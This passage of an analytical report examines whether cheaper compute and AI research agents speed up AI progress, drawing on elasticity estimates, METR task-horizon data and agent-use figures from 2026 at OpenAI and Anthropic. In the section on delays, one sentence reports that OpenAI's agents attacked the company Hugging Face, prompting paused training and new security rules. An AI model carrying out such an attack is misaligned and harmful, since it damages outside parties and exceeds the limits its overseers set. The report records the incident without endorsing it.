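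| Sample or method | Observations | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
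| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The results of Whitfill and Wu's checks are qualitatively similar, as they say, in the right-hand column but not in the left-hand one. There, calculating the price of compute differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is slightly below 1 and not clearly different from it. The case for strong substitution therefore depends on how one calculates that price, which involves guesswork.

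The standard errors in the table also leave out most of the uncertainty about the data. When Whitfill and Wu allow for it, the standard errors of the two main estimates rise to 0.66 and 0.42. The second estimate, −0.10, plus two standard errors is 0.74, so compute and researchers could be moderate complements in the second version too.

### Why the specification decides the answer

Both versions start from the fact that compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' time, while laboratories spent a growing share of their money on it. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are using it to replace something else. So if the input is compute, it is a substitute for researchers' time.

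But near-frontier experiments became more expensive. If compute gets 30 times cheaper while the largest training run grows 3,000-fold, an experiment with 1% of that run's compute costs 100 times as much as before. When buyers spend a larger share of their budget on something as its price rises, they evidently can't easily replace it. So if the input is experiments, the same spending suggests that experiments and researchers are complements.

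Whitfill and Wu mention a possible way to choose between the versions. If compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed drastically. This would be a good test with independent data on research compute, but they had none, so they assumed that every laboratory's research compute was one-third of its training compute in every year. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second equation. A laboratory that trained an unusually large model automatically has unusually high research compute that year, so including training compute would change the estimate even if the first version were correct. Having training compute on both sides also helps to explain why the second version accounts for 98% of the variation.

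The figure of one-third comes from OpenAI's $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training. Whitfill and Wu applied it to Epoch's figures for individual models, which cover only final training runs, whereas the $3 billion evidently covered much more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* also notes that it isn't clear what OpenAI counted under each heading. By Denain and Wu's later estimate, OpenAI spent $9.40 on other research and development for every dollar of final runs. That is 28 times the assumed ratio. (Cheryl Wu co-wrote both papers.)

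An error of this size doesn't affect the estimate of σ if it is the same every year, because multiplying research compute by 28 shifts the line upwards on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. Lasting differences between laboratories don't affect the estimate either, because the regression gives each laboratory its own constant. Only changes in the ratio over time would distort it. Epoch's figures can't show whether the ratio changed, because they cover about one year per company.

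In the first version, σ would stay above 1 even if research compute had grown much less than training compute. If compute became 30 times cheaper relative to wages over the decade, roughly in line with the GPU prices in the section on price-performance, σ = 2.58 means that compute per employee rose about 6,500-fold. If research compute grew by a factor ten times smaller than training compute did, the rise was 650-fold and σ is 1.9. For σ to drop below 1, that factor would have to be more than 200 times smaller.

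The second version is much more fragile. If research compute is always one-third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure how laboratories adjust that number when prices change, but in their data it is constant by assumption. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The value near zero is therefore weak evidence for perfect complements, although the idea behind the second version may still be right.

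### The dispute between Epoch and Davidson

σ became important in a debate about whether AI progress could accelerate on fixed hardware. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, better algorithms let a laboratory run more of these systems on the same chips, and the systems then find better algorithms. Whether this loop accelerates depends on σ.

Whitfill and Wu give conditions for explosive progress, stated here in the notation of the equation for producing ideas. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when λ/β, the return to research, is above 1. If σ equals 1 and compute has half the weight, the return must be above 2. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, and an explosion requires a negative β. A negative β would mean that discoveries make further percentage gains easier, and even a constant staff of humans would set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this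 fairly implausible.

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) quotes Epoch AI's argument that such a loop would soon run out of compute. Epoch conceded that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, but noted that complements are common elsewhere in the economy. Oberfield and Raval, for example, estimated in 2014 that the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch thought that an elasticity that low would stop the loop before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson reconstructs the argument with ρ rounded to −0.4, which implies that unlimited researchers with today's compute could speed up progress at most sixfold.

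Davidson considers this ceiling implausibly low because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scales, stop them early and optimise all the laboratory's software. A washing-machine manufacturer has no comparable options. Davidson thinks the maximum speed-up is probably above 30, which implies that σ is between about 0.83 and 1.

He also doubts that estimates from factories apply at all. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas the debate about AI involves changes of many orders of magnitude. They also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, but not what happens when its workers become cleverer or think faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a laboratory's researchers were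 as good as its best one. Over longer periods, economists find values closer to 1, perhaps because firms invent production methods that suit whichever input has become plentiful.

These are good reasons not to rely on 0.7, but they don't show what the value should be instead. The ceiling that Davidson rejects is derived from σ, while his own estimate of the ceiling, as he acknowledges, is based on conversations and judgement. He gives only a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

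The growth of compute relative to researchers is a stronger objection to 0.7. One critic estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet started the current boom, while the number of researchers at the frontier had grown by three or four. If the number of researchers grew by four, compute per researcher rose 10,000-fold. If the two inputs were also equally scarce in 2012 and σ is 0.7, one per cent more compute would now raise research effort by only about 0.02%. But laboratories spend billions of dollars on compute and their researchers queue for chips, which suggests that the gain is larger.

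A σ of 0.7 is hard to defend by arguing that compute was extremely scarce in 2012 and that the two inputs have only now come into balance. Extra researchers in 2012 would then have been almost worthless, which seems implausible given how much people have discovered since. Falling prices don't explain the shift either, because at σ = 0.7 a 30-fold fall in the relative price of compute would raise compute per researcher only 11-fold.

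### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

The best reply to this objection is that laboratories need experiments large enough to be informative about their next model, rather than compute as such. If each experiment must use 1% of the compute of the largest training run, most of the increase in compute since 2012 went into making experiments bigger, and their number may hardly have changed. Laboratories would then have had to buy more compute every year to keep running as many useful experiments as before. On this view, low substitution between compute and researchers is compatible with both the rising spending and the queues.

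If GPT-4.5's final run cost $350 million, an experiment of this size would have cost OpenAI about $3.5 million in 2024. The company spent roughly $4.5 billion on other research and development compute that year, enough for about 1,300 such experiments.

Davidson gives two reasons why near-frontier experiments may not be a bottleneck. First, researchers may learn to draw conclusions from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the largest run's compute. Second, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign of that.

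The second answer is weakened by the fact that the number for the whole world can fall while it stays constant inside a leading laboratory, as long as that laboratory's research compute grows as fast as its training runs. A laboratory that raises its spending on each model from $1 million to $100 million can also raise its spending on experiments 100-fold. Its staff also grew over the same period, which may have made up for a shortage of experiments.

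How far researchers can make up for limited compute depends on the type of improvement. Small experiments would have understated the value of Transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. But researchers can use small experiments to test changes that save about the same share of compute at any scale.

In computer chess, experiments don't have to grow. Stockfish's developers can play test games at the same speed however strong the program becomes, so faster machines let them run more tests. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* measured research effort by the number of tests and found that Stockfish's efficiency grew about 0.83 times as fast as the number of tests, with a standard error of 0.15. But Epoch warned that experiments for AI systems may not need less compute as software improves.

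### What cheaper chips would do on their own

If the price of computing falls to a tenth and a laboratory keeps the same budget, researchers and division of compute, its research effort rises by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6 for values of σ from 0.7 to 2.5. This assumes that compute itself is the input.

If the input is near-frontier experiments, the laboratory's largest training run also becomes ten times as big, and each experiment has to grow tenfold to remain informative. The laboratory can then run only as many experiments as before, so research effort doesn't change, whatever the value of σ. The larger training run still produces a better model, but faster hardware no longer speeds up the search for algorithms. This would also undermine Whitfill and colleagues' argument for proportional growth, in which growing experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

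Spending more money has the same effect as cheaper chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If it also trains each model with three times the compute, it can run larger experiments but not more of them.

A laboratory could avoid this by keeping its largest training run at the same size. It could then run ten times as many near-frontier experiments, which would raise research effort 2.4-fold at σ = 0.7 and not at all at σ = 0. But it would give up the direct gain from a larger model while its competitors took it.

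The real effect is probably between these cases, because some experiments have to grow with the models and others don't. If the size an experiment needs to be grows with the square root of the largest training run, a tenfold fall in the price of computing lets a laboratory run 3.2 times as many experiments, each 3.2 times as large, on the same budget. With the same researchers and σ = 0.7, research effort then rises by about 70%, and a ten-year programme takes about six years, instead of the one year it would take if research sped up in proportion to the hardware.

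## Task horizon: the best case for proportional growth, and its break after 2024

Even a tenfold fall in the price of computing may not double the speed of an AI laboratory's research, so the claim about levels fits these laboratories poorly. The claim about growth rates could still hold, because it requires only a constant elasticity, however small. The best evidence for it is the task horizon, which grew exponentially for six years while OpenAI's compute also grew exponentially.

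### How METR measures the horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tests AI agents on more than 200 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent tries every task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

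The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks that the agents complete. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours on METR's original tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

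The people METR hires don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who knew the code well would be faster. The tasks are also self-contained and a program can check the results, which makes them tidier than most real work.

### Two trends and two equations

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker start from the observation that the horizon and the compute that laboratories used for training and experiments both grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. To measure compute, they estimated OpenAI's spending since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, leaving out the cost of serving users. They then converted dollars into FLOP, which required some guesswork about the chips OpenAI used and how busy it kept them. On a logarithmic scale, both trends are nearly straight lines with nearly the same slope.

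Their first equation links the horizon Y to effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute C:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function at this stage. Let η (eta) be the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute rises by one per cent. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so

growth rate of Y = η × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A).

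The second equation is the one for producing ideas, with experimental compute E as the only research input. In the long run it makes A grow at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Substituting this gives

growth rate of Y = η × (growth rate of C + λ/β × growth rate of E).

If laboratories always divide their compute between training and experiments in the same way, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, and the equation becomes

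growth rate of Y = η × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total compute.

Both growth rates were constant in the data, so η must have been constant too, which means F is a power law. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate η at about 0.45 and quote an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, the horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute (0.45 × (1 + 0.95)), which is close to the nearly equal slopes they observed. The agreement is encouraging, but the 0.95 comes from a calculation that counts researchers as an input along with compute.

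An η of 0.45 also means that, with the same algorithms, doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by only 37%, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. So even in the best case for proportional growth, the level of the horizon is far from proportional to the level of compute.

### The assumptions behind the result

Leaving out human researchers matters least. Including them, with two-thirds of the weight in research and their number growing 1.6-fold a year, lowers the effect of halving compute growth from 50% to about 45%. The effect stays large because most of it comes directly through training, which needs no new algorithms. Leaving out AI systems that do research matters more, because they could make the horizon accelerate while compute grows as before.

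Whitfill and colleagues show that dropping the assumption of constant shares causes only a small error under either of two conditions, both of which they consider plausible. Either training and experimental compute grow at similar rates, or, with λ/β at 0.95, they have roughly equal shares of the total. But final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, a figure the paper itself uses in a later check. The second condition therefore fails, and the result depends on training and experimental compute growing at similar rates.

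The power law is partly a finding, since it follows from the two trends if the rest of the model is right. But the trends cover only the years to 2025, and forecasting with the law requires assuming that it also holds for much larger amounts of compute.

### A test on two families of models

In the model, the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute when algorithms are held fixed. Whitfill and colleagues tested this prediction on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes in much the same way, so they differ mainly in compute. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. They also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

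They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, which cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, the slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). The largest models did somewhat worse than the fit predicted.

This levelling off may result from how Meta trained Llama. Meta trained all three sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. In the models behind METR's trend, that ratio has probably stayed closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues therefore calculated how much compute each model would have needed to reach the same loss with an ideal balance of text and parameters. After this adjustment, R² rose to 0.949. A curve that flattens as compute grows fits slightly better, at 0.972, so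 they don't rule out declining returns.

The straight line supports only the first equation. All models in a family use the same algorithms, so comparing them can't show whether experimental compute produces better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

We can also use the slope to estimate algorithmic progress, by subtracting the contribution of training compute from the growth of the horizon. The result is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold estimate for pre-training, but the 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the agreement is weak evidence.

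### What slower compute growth would cost

OpenAI had projected its compute spending up to 2030. Whitfill and colleagues converted those projections into FLOP, assuming that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Under that assumption, total compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

In their model, AI agents reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for one-month tasks at 80% success is seven years, because agents reach that harder target later and a slowdown delays later milestones more. For example, if the growth rate halved in 2028, each later year of progress would take two years, so a milestone expected in 2029 would come in 2030, and one expected in 2032 would come in 2036.

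Declining returns to compute would make the delays much longer. With the flattening curve, agents reach one-week tasks seven years later than on the old trend, instead of two years later as in the main version. The difference comes from small deviations from a straight line in two families of models, so the length of any delay is very uncertain.

### The break in METR's series

In January 2026, two months after the paper came out, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. It kept the old estimates for the three oldest models.

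The new set barely changed the doubling time for the full series, but it made the recent acceleration clearer. The last column of the table compares horizon growth with compute growth, assuming that compute kept doubling about every 196 days, as the nearly equal slopes suggest.

| Models released | Doubling time in days, old tasks | Doubling time in days, new tasks | Horizon growth per year, new tasks | Horizon growth ÷ compute growth, new tasks |
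|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6-fold | 1.0 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9-fold | 1.5 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold | 2.2 |

On the old tasks, the ratio since 2024 is 1.8. The true change was probably larger on both sets of tasks, because the figure for the full series includes the fast years. Before 2024, the ratio must have been below 1.

Compute would have had to grow 17-fold a year to keep the ratio at 1, but it grew much more slowly. OpenAI's compute stayed close to its trend until 2025, and across the industry, the computing power that companies added each quarter grew more slowly after 2023 than it had that year. Some of the chips bought in the 2023 boom may not have affected models until a year or two later. But even the sixfold growth in 2023 amounts to only 2.6 doublings, while the task horizon has doubled 4.1 times a year since 2024.

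This undermines the derivation's starting point, because the horizon no longer grew at a constant rate. The equation can still produce the faster growth if one of its constants changed. With a ratio of 1 and η at 0.45, λ/β must be 1.2. To get a ratio of 2.2, either λ/β must more than triple, to about 3.9, or η must more than double, to about 1.0. Either would be a very large change in a quantity the model treats as fixed.

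Later measurements leave little doubt that growth stayed fast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, though her own guess was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR soon put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had reached about five.

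METR published another update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, though no model succeeded at work that depends on judgement.

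GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 3.6 hours on the tasks METR used in January. At the old rate, horizons would not have reached a 40-hour week until mid-2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. The comparison is rough because the two measurements use different tasks, but horizons were growing much faster than the old rate, whereas Whitfill and colleagues had expected a compute shortage to slow their growth.

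### Could it be a measurement error?

METR's estimates become much less reliable as models approach the end of its task set. To locate the horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and few were left. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the acceleration of those months might be a statistical artefact. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

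These doubts affect the estimates for 2026 more than those for 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on the new tasks. Opus 4.5, released 560 days later, had a horizon of 320 minutes, so the horizon doubled six times, or once every 93 days. Even if GPT-4o was at the top of its interval (10 minutes) and Opus 4.5 at the bottom (170 minutes), the horizon doubled every 137 days, still much faster than the old trend.

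A systematic error is harder to exclude, because the intervals don't cover it. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Thomas Kwa of METR relays a colleague's warning that if these estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. But at the old rate, Opus 4.5 would have had a horizon of only 36 minutes. For that to be its true horizon, METR would have to have overstated it ninefold, which seems far too much for an error of this kind. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also began to rise roughly twice as fast in early 2024.

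It is much less certain that agents improved as fast at real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmarks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. He estimates that the horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes on OpenAI's actual research tasks and 9 minutes on Google's, less than a thirtieth of what the benchmarks imply. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

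The same kind of data show more progress at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it reached 35% in October, well above the March figure for tasks half as long. The horizon at success rates in this range therefore more than doubled in seven months. This is at least as fast as the old trend, but it doesn't confirm a doubling every three months.

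### Reinforcement learning and longer runs

Training methods changed at about the same time as the trend. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. Laboratories had used little compute for this before the first reasoning models, so they could expand it very quickly without increasing their total compute at the same rate.

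For example, suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a lab's training compute, and the lab raises that share to 50% over two years while its total training compute quadruples every year. The total grows 16-fold, but the compute for reinforcement learning grows 800-fold. After that, the share can at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning can outgrow the total by at most another factor of two. Whitfill and colleagues' model can't represent this shift because it counts every FLOP of training alike, so the gain would show up as better algorithms.

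If reinforcement learning caused the break, the acceleration is temporary. Two years of doubling every 89 days put the horizon about two and a half years ahead of where the old rate would have left it. Growth then returns to the old rate, but the horizon stays that far ahead. By this account, a slowdown should have become visible in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time reported in November, 3.6 months, is longer than the 2.9 months in METR's January table but still far below the old 6.5 months. The increase could be the start of a slowdown or the result of new tasks.

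Agents also use more compute on each task than they used to. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, and an agent can test its own work and try again. METR limits how much each agent may write, but it checks that the limit is high enough for the model to do well. If the horizon rises because agents run for longer, the rise is partly due to hardware, but Whitfill and colleagues' series omits this compute because it covers only training and experiments. With a broader measure of compute, the horizon's growth might therefore look closer to proportional. Longer runs can't keep the horizon growing fast indefinitely, since at some point the agent costs more than the person it would replace.

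### AI help came too late to explain the break

The most consequential explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research that improves them. In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and it attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI.

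Outsiders can't properly check that conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

Even if METR is right, the acceleration at Anthropic began too late to explain the earlier break. It began in October 2025, and METR's January table ends with a model released in November 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives METR's comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). The horizon was already doubling about every three months during almost exactly that period. Any acceleration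 from AI help would therefore be in addition to the first one.

Reinforcement learning and longer runs are therefore the more plausible causes of the break in 2024 and 2025, and AI help may have since replaced part of their contribution. The horizon series shows no sign of a second acceleration, but the measurements are so imprecise that one could easily have gone undetected.

### Faster hardware on its own

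Even if Whitfill and colleagues' original model is right and the horizon grows in proportion to total compute, better hardware supplies only about a third of the growth in compute, according to the industry-wide figures in the section on data centres. The share at a single laboratory may differ.

Therefore, if price-performance improves twice as fast while spending grows at the same rate, compute grows only a third faster. The task horizon then also grows a third faster, so it reaches any fixed milestone in three-quarters of the time.

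The table shows how long it would take to get from GPT-5's task horizon of 3.6 hours to one month of work (167 hours), which is about five and a half doublings. At the old rate of one doubling every 196 days, that would take 36 months.

| Change from the start | Compute growth per year | Months to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3-fold | 36 |
| Price-performance grows at twice the rate | 4.9-fold | 27 |
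| Price-performance stops improving | 2.2-fold | 54 |
| Total compute grows at twice the rate | 10.9-fold | 18 |

Doubling the rate of hardware progress brings the milestone forward by 25%, not 50%. The data centre section's estimates of hardware's share range from about 21% to 44%, which would put the saving between 17% and 31%. Including human researchers, whose numbers don't increase when chips improve, lowers the central estimate from 25% to about 23%.

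The break after 2024 may further reduce the effect of faster hardware. If the extra growth came from sources that don't depend on compute, faster hardware would speed up only the older part of the trend. The horizon doubled about 4.1 times a year after 2024, and the old relationship with compute accounts for 1.9 of those doublings. If that part grew a third faster, the horizon would double about 0.6 more times a year and reach the milestone only 13% sooner.

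## Automated research in 2026: compute that does the researchers' work

In the calculations so far, faster hardware let a laboratory run more experiments and train larger models, but did not add researchers. But in 2026, leading laboratories handed much of their daily research work to AI agents. Agents run on chips, so extra compute can now add labour as well as experiments.

Automated research partly meets the requirement of the old speed-doubling argument that researchers run on the hardware they improve. But people still decide what to study, and the agents work mostly on software, not chips. Extra chips also let a laboratory run more agents without making each one think faster. This is therefore closer to Solomonoff's growing community of artificial researchers than to Yudkowsky's ever faster engineers.

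### What changes when compute supplies labour

Suppose a laboratory gets ten times the compute but hires nobody. Experiments and researchers' work each have half the weight in its research effort. The table uses the constant-elasticity function from the section on AI laboratories, where σ measures how easily compute and labour replace each other.

| Who does the researchers' work | Research effort at σ = 0.7 | Research effort at σ = 1 | Research effort at σ = 2.5 |
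|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| People and agents, equal weights | 4.4 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Agents only | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, compute supplies everything that research needs. The laboratory has ten times the agents and ten times the experiments, so it no longer matters how well agents and experiments can substitute for each other. Full automation would make research effort proportional to compute, but output would rise less than proportionally if some agents duplicated each other's work.

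Even this result does not hold if experiments have to grow with the largest training run. The laboratory then has ten times as many agents but no more useful experiments than before, and its research effort rises only 2.4- to 4.6-fold, as in the first row.

### How much work the agents do

OpenAI said that the share of research compute used by its internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, but that increase alone doesn't show how large the share became. It must have started at 1% or less, because a share can't exceed 100%. It could have ended at 5% or at 50%, for example, and from either level it can't grow 100-fold again.

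OpenAI published more useful figures in September 2026. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time in total than the humans worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department, measured by the amount of text the agents produced, had already risen 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026.

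Much of the increase in spending came very late. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes a chart in which median spending rises from about $150 a day in early July to roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that staff had just received access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the jump may reflect a higher price per word rather than more work.

Running time is also a poor measure of results. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. The agents were much more helpful with technical problems, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong.

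Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). Claude leads at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, where Claude does large pieces of a task under close direction, but no area had reached level 5. About 30,000 agents were at work at any time on the company's most-used internal platform.

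Anthropic derived the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index measures who does the work, not how long it takes, so a task counts as led by Claude even if a person would have finished it just as soon. Ghaffary therefore goes too far in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* by calling the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

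Amdahl's law also applies to faster coding, because people have to review the code. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the bottleneck.

Agents have also improved at work that takes more judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite another comparison, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

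### The pace of progress changed much less

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has stayed close to its trend. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rate of about 16 points a year. If the pace had doubled when GPT-5 came out, the best score would have been about 180 by then.

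Naam also sees little sign of an acceleration in OpenAI's research tasks. Anthropic checked its own pace during 2026 and found no sustained doubling, although Mythos Preview made the trend harder to read. On Anthropic's version of the index, its models gained 15.5 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast. Moving the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, raised the second rate to 67.4 points a year, 4.3 times as fast as before the break.

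The estimate more than doubles because few models came after the later break, so Mythos largely determines the slope. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it.

METR's investigation at Anthropic is the best evidence that AI help had begun to matter. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration there. If so, AI alone made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast.

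A speed-up of that size would be remarkable for any research organisation, but it is tiny compared with the growth in agent use. Such a gap is to be expected when an input starts from almost nothing. If agents supply 0.1% of research effort and their number grows tenfold, total effort rises by about 1%. The next tenfold increase adds about 9%, and the one after that adds 82%.

The acceleration at Anthropic is also compatible with the steady public trend. Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, so a company that starts behind the leader can speed up for some time before the trend changes. Each unit of progress also requires more research spending than before, according to Noahpinion's summary of Garicano and Imas.

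### Delays and self-reported gains

Agents may have had a larger effect than any index could show by September. After an agent helps test an idea in July, the idea must still pass larger tests and be used in a training run, and the laboratory must release the model before outsiders can score it. Most of the rise in OpenAI's daily spending on agents came in July and August, too late to contribute much to a model released in early September.

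That summer, OpenAI paused some training and imposed new security rules after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that in the week after it tightened the rules for Astra on 7 August, it used 59% fewer chips for reinforcement learning on models of that class. Researchers moved their work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so total computing use stayed nearly level while work on the strongest model slowed.

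A controlled trial could avoid the delay by measuring how much faster researchers work. METR's earlier trial found that early-2025 AI models slowed experienced programmers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models speed them up but that the method has become unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, because they expected AI to save them a lot of time on that work. The trial therefore probably understated the gain. Many participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long a single task took.

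Surveys probably err in the other direction. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

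Nearly all the figures on agent use come from companies that sell agents and choose which figures to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases, and warns that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme acceleration in advance.

### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

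Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong AI help must be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in hardware or staff. A better model makes research more productive, the research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce a better model. The loop sustains an acceleration if

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1.

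They set the return to research, the ratio from the section on training algorithms, at 1. A unit of efficiency is one step on the natural logarithmic scale, or a 2.7-fold improvement. They estimate from Epoch's data on scores and training compute that one unit adds 6.5 points to the index, so a doubling adds about 4.5.

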